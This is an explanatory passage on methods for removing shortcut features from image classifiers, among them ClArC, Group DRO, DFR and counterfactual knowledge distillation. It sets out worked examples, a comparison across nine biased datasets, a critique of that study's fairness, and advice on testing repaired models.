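To compute the vector, the auditor needs images with and without the feature, preferably from a single class. The auditor can train a linear classifier on them, as in the mannequin test, but Delzer and Bender usually got better results with the covariance between the activations and the feature's label, divided by the label's variance. For a feature that is either present or absent, this equals the average activation with the feature minus the average without it.

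Suppose a layer has two neurons, one for horses and one for tags. Tagged horse photographs have average activations of (3, 4) and untagged ones (3, 0). The difference is (0, 4), or v = (0, 1) after scaling to length 1. ClArC's projection then replaces the activations a of every image with

h(a) = (I − vvᵀ)a + vvᵀz

where I is the identity matrix and z is the average for images without the feature, here (3, 0). The first term removes whatever lies along v, and the second puts back the amount that an untagged image would have. A car with a tag goes from (0.5, 4) to (0.5, 0).

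With only a few tagged photographs, the vector can easily be wrong. If those photographs happen to show very clear horses and their average is (6, 4), the difference is (3, 4) and v becomes (0.6, 0.8). The table shows the results of applying both vectors to three photographs.

| Photograph | Original activations | After removing (0, 1) | After removing (0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse without a tag | (4, 0) | (4, 0) | (3.64, −0.48) |
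| Car without a tag | (0.5, 0) | (0.5, 0) | (1.4, 1.2) |
| Car with a tag | (0.5, 4) | (0.5, 0) | (−0.52, 2.64) |

With the wrong vector, the tag still separates the two cars, and the difference between the horse and the untagged car on the horse neuron shrinks from 3.5 to 2.24. The repair has left part of the shortcut in place and removed some of the useful evidence. Computing the vector from photographs of several classes can have the same effect, because if all the tagged photographs show horses, the vector also includes the difference between horses and everything else.

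Projective ClArC (P-ClArC), one of several ClArC methods, inserts the formula above as an extra layer. The auditor may then fine-tune the layers after it, but not those before it, because changing the earlier layers could move the feature to a different direction. Augmentative ClArC uses the average of the tagged images as z, so that every image seems to have a tag. It always needs fine-tuning, because otherwise the model would classify every image as a horse.

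Right Reason ClArC (RR-ClArC) fine-tunes the model with a penalty, λ · (gradient · v)², on its sensitivity to the feature's direction v, instead of editing the activations. An auditor can apply this penalty to only some classes, whereas a projection removes the direction for every class, including any for which it is valid evidence.

### Giving rare images more weight

Two well-known methods don't use explanations. They divide the images into groups by class and by whether they contain the spurious feature, so "horse with a tag" and "horse without a tag" are separate groups. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all images, so a group of 8 images out of 800 hardly affects that average.

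Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) minimises the loss of the worst group instead. In practice, it trains on all groups but keeps increasing the weight of those with a high loss. A large network can still reach a low loss by memorising the 8 images, so Group DRO needs strong limits on the size of the network's weights.

Deep feature reweighting (DFR) assumes that the network has already learned the useful features but that its last layer relies too much on the spurious one. DFR retrains only that layer, on a small set with the same number of images from every group. The smallest group therefore limits the size of the set.

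### Generated images and a teacher

Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) creates more of the rare images. A counterfactual is a version of an image with as little changed as possible to make the model give a different answer. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, describe the procedure:

1. A generative model alters each image until the biased model changes its answer.
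2. A teacher, either a person or another model, judges whether the true class has changed too.
3. If it hasn't, the altered image joins the training data with its original label.
4. The biased model trains on the enlarged dataset. The steps can be repeated.

Suppose a model detects smiles partly by a bold watermark. The generator may change the model's prediction from "not smiling" to "smiling" by making the watermark bolder and leaving the mouth unchanged. The teacher sees that the person still isn't smiling, so the dataset gains an unsmiling face with a bold watermark, the kind of image it lacked. The teacher doesn't have to know beforehand that watermarks are a problem. Unlike Group DRO and DFR, CFKD can work even when the dataset starts with no such images.

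The success of counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) depends heavily on the teacher and the generator. On a simple synthetic dataset, human teachers improved the model, though less than a teacher model trained on unbiased data did. A teacher that answered at random reduced the model's accuracy to chance. On tissue images from breast cancer patients, CFKD raised the average group accuracy from 55.3% to 78.7% with a generator that Bender and colleagues had developed earlier. With three other generators, the accuracy stayed at 55.3% or fell.

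The next table compares what the repairs need. The running times come from Delzer and Bender, who used about 1,000 images per dataset. An epoch is one pass through the training images.

| Repair | What the auditor must supply | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Edit the data | The feature's location, or some other way to change it | Editing, then retraining |
| Penalise explanations | A marked area for each image | Training with an extra gradient |
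| P-ClArC | Labels for the feature in at least one class | Seconds for the vector, a minute or two of fine-tuning |
| RR-ClArC | The same labels | Sometimes over 200 epochs, for each of many settings |
| DFR | Class and feature labels for a small balanced set | A few epochs on the last layer |
| Group DRO | Class and feature labels for all training and validation images | Often several hundred epochs, up to two hours |
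| CFKD | A teacher's judgement of every generated image | The most computing, including a generative model |

CFKD needs no labels for the spurious feature, but it does need a person to judge the counterfactuals. With four per image, as in that study, there would be about 4,000 to judge.

### A comparison on nine biased datasets

Delzer and Bender compared five of these methods in April 2026, under conditions meant to resemble medicine, with few images and a very strong spurious correlation. They used five classification tasks with two classes each:

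- **Squares:** is a small square dark or bright? The spurious feature is the brightness of the background.
- **Smiling:** is a celebrity smiling? Every photograph has a watermark, which is usually bolder if the person is smiling.
- **Blond:** is a celebrity blond? The spurious feature is gender.
- **Camelyon17:** does a tissue sample contain cancer? The samples come from two hospitals whose images have different colour casts.
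- **Follicles:** is an ovarian follicle at an early stage or growing? The valid sign is the number of cell layers, but growing follicles are also usually larger.

The researchers used Follicles as it was. For each of the other datasets, they made two versions of 1,000 images each. In the symmetric version, 98% of one class and 2% of the other had the spurious feature. In the asymmetric version, the shares were 50% and 2%. Each minority group (a rare combination of class and feature) therefore had 8 training images and 2 validation images.

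They trained one network per version in the ordinary way. The network trained on symmetric Squares classified every training image correctly and scored 97.5% on the validation images. On a test set with equal groups, it scored 51.1% overall and only 1.8% in its worst group. A network that looked only at the background would be expected to score about the same, since the background gives the right answer for 98% of the validation images and half of the balanced test images.

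The next table gives the average group accuracy on test images after each repair. The methods that need labels for the spurious feature used the true labels. The last row is the mean of the column.

| Dataset version | Uncorrected | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1% | 94.5% | 79.6% | 78.6% | 61.3% | 52.1% |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1% | 91.5% | 92.4% | 85.2% | 77.1% | 73.9% |
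| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3% | 79.6% | 68.7% | 65.9% | 56.3% | 57.5% |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4% | 86.6% | 80.5% | 65.6% | 64.0% | 58.2% |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7% | 79.1% | 74.5% | 74.4% | 73.0% | 73.1% |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2% | 87.2% | 78.6% | 77.1% | 77.2% | 76.9% |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3% | 78.7% | 81.3% | 72.1% | 72.6% | 63.2% |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4% | 75.4% | 75.1% | 81.5% | 81.0% | 81.8% |
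| Follicles | 72.5% | 83.9% | 79.8% | 76.6% | 79.2% | 82.7% |
| Mean | 64.7% | 84.1% | 78.9% | 75.2% | 71.3% | 68.8% |

CFKD had the highest score in six of the nine versions. It failed on asymmetric Camelyon17, where the average score didn't change and the worst group's score fell from 42.1% to 36.2%. The researchers couldn't tell why from the generated tissue images, because they weren't pathologists and nobody knows what an ideal counterfactual would look like.

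An improved average can also hide a group on which the model still does no better than chance. After CFKD, accuracy on the worst group in symmetric Smiling was 51.2%, up from 7.3%. In symmetric Camelyon17, it was 45.9%, compared with 68.7% after RR-ClArC.

DFR often did almost nothing because most of the networks had already memorised the 32 balanced images it used. Their training scores show that there was hardly any error left to correct. DFR did much better on Follicles, where it had 372 images and the network initially classified only 81.6% of them correctly.

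### Using labels from SpRAy

True labels for a spurious feature are rarely available, so the researchers repeated the comparison with labels from SpRAy. For the five versions where this worked, they had to draw most of the groups by hand on plots of the heatmaps, because automatic clustering almost never gave usable ones. (One sentence in the paper names symmetric Smiling among the versions they dropped, but the tables show that it was the asymmetric one.)

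The second column below gives the share of correct labels in the group where SpRAy did worst. The others give the average group accuracy after each repair. CFKD doesn't use these labels, so its scores are the same as before.

| Dataset version | Correct labels, worst group | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 81.8% | 86.8% | 76.1% | 64.2% | 52.1% |
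| Squares, asymmetric | 98.4% | 90.4% | 76.2% | 76.8% | 68.8% |
| Smiling, symmetric | 20.0% | 57.0% | 64.6% | 59.6% | 54.0% |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 64.5% | 75.8% | 76.5% | 77.0% | 77.5% |
| Follicles | 63.4% | 68.8% | 78.3% | 73.5% | 76.1% |

In symmetric Smiling, SpRAy put 30 unsmiling faces in the group with a bold watermark, but only 6 of them belonged there. This surprised the researchers because SpRAy's best-known success was finding a copyright tag, but here every picture had a watermark and only its opacity varied.

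Of the 20 scores, 14 are lower than with true labels, as expected, and five are higher. RR-ClArC made the Follicles model worse than it had been without any repair. On Squares, RR-ClArC gained 7.2 points in the symmetric version and P-ClArC lost 9 in the asymmetric one. SpRAy's labels were almost perfect for both versions, so differences of this size must come mostly from something else.

The likely cause is the way the researchers chose among the repaired models. They tried many settings and kept the model with the best average group accuracy on the validation images, but a minority group had only two validation images, so each one changed the average by 12.5 points. In a symmetric version, a model that gets 30% of minority images right would have a 0.3⁴, or about 0.8%, chance of getting all four minority validation images right. If 100 such models made their mistakes independently, the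 chance that at least one would get all four right and look like a success would be 56%.

When the researchers ranked the RR-ClArC models for the Smiling faces using SpRAy's labels, the model ranked twelfth would have done about as well on the test images as the best model with true labels. The repair had worked in that model, but the researchers couldn't identify it from the validation images.

### How fair the comparison was

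Bender co-invented CFKD, and Delzer also worked on the 2025 paper about it. The 2025 and 2026 papers report identical CFKD scores on all five datasets they share, so the 2026 study isn't an independent check of the method.

CFKD also had an advantage over the other methods because its teacher was a model trained on a version of the data without the spurious correlation. An auditor who had such data could train on it instead of repairing the model. The teacher stands in for a human expert, which is reasonable for smiles and hair colour, but a pathologist would make some mistakes on generated images of tissue.

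DFR was at a disadvantage because its inventors recommend using images that the network hasn't trained on, and Delzer and Bender did not do this, so that all the methods would have the same data. They also applied Group DRO to models that were already trained, although it is usually used to train a model from the start.

The study used only one uncorrected network per version, so it is hard to know how much the scores would vary if someone repeated it. The two papers give some indication, since both start from an average of 55.3% on symmetric Camelyon17 but reach 71.9% and 63.2% after DFR. CFKD's 1.2-point lead over DFR on Follicles, where the test set has about 150 images, therefore means little. Its leads of 9 to 15 points over the next-best method on symmetric Squares, symmetric Smiling and asymmetric Blond are harder to explain by chance, though the unbiased teacher may account for some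 of them.

### Removing watermarks from the training images

A repaired model can relearn the same shortcut if its developers retrain it on the same data. In October 2026, Schnake and colleagues therefore tested whether they could use explanations to clean the images themselves. They added a watermark to every handwritten six in a training set, in three variants: a horizontal stripe, a dotted line in varying places and a small signature.

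As with the heart recordings, they expressed each image as a sum of standard parts. An algorithm had learned a dictionary of 400 parts, mostly pen strokes, from the watermarked images. LRP gave each part a heatmap, and the researchers subtracted the parts whose relevance overlapped most with the watermark. They then trained on the cleaned images and tested on digits of all classes. A fifth of the test images had a watermark, regardless of the digit.

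For all three variants, this method at its best came within 0.7 points of training on images that had never had a watermark, and it removed only 1.0% to 5.8% of the parts. Removing pixels by their LRP relevance also helped, but required more removals. Methods that removed square patches, wave patterns or wavelets (short, localised waves) didn't beat the uncorrected model on the stripe or the dotted line.

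Blanking out pixels or patches failed because it left grey areas with sharp edges where the watermark had been. These areas appeared only on sixes, so a network could use them just as it had used the watermark. The heatmaps of several retrained models still highlighted the same place.

The test was easier than a real repair in some respects. The researchers told each method exactly where the watermark was. They also tried many amounts of removal and reported the best result, judged on test images without the spurious correlation. An auditor may not have such images. The paper's main text describes training models from scratch, while its supplement describes fine-tuning the old ones. If the supplement is right, the result doesn't show that a new model trained on the cleaned data would avoid the shortcut. The small grey digits in the test are also far simpler than photographs, which would need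 a dictionary with many more parts.

### Shortcuts that the repair doesn't cover

Even a perfect repair removes only the feature it targets. A few Camelyon17 images from one hospital had a black bar across them, and in the symmetric version the bar appeared only in images of healthy tissue. SpRAy grouped the images by this bar instead of the colour cast. It often grouped the images of blond and non-blond celebrities by background colour.

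Delzer and Bender had not planted the bar or the background colour. Smaller datasets contain more such coincidences, and a model that can no longer use the colour cast may start to use the bar. The researchers couldn't measure whether this happened because they had no labels for either feature. An auditor should run SpRAy again after a repair, because the old model's heatmaps can't show what the new one relies on.

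### Testing without the spurious correlation

The shortcut still raises accuracy on the original test set, so someone with only the original sugar beet images would have rejected the repaired network for scoring 95% instead of 99%. The auditor needs test images in which the spurious feature no longer appears with its usual label, such as horses without tags and cars with tags, and should report accuracy separately for each group.

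The number of images in the smallest group matters more than the total. If a model's true accuracy in a group is 80%, its score on 100 images from that group will usually fall between 72% and 88%. On two images, its score can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. When real examples are this rare, collecting a few dozen more may help more than trying another repair method. The auditor should use some of them to choose a model and the rest to test the one chosen.

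Edited or generated images can fill some of the gaps in the data. But a model repaired with edited images may have learned to ignore the tag only where the editing left traces, so the test should also include real photographs, ideally from another source. If the repaired model does well on cars with pasted tags but still classifies real tagged photographs without horses as horse images, the repair hasn't worked.
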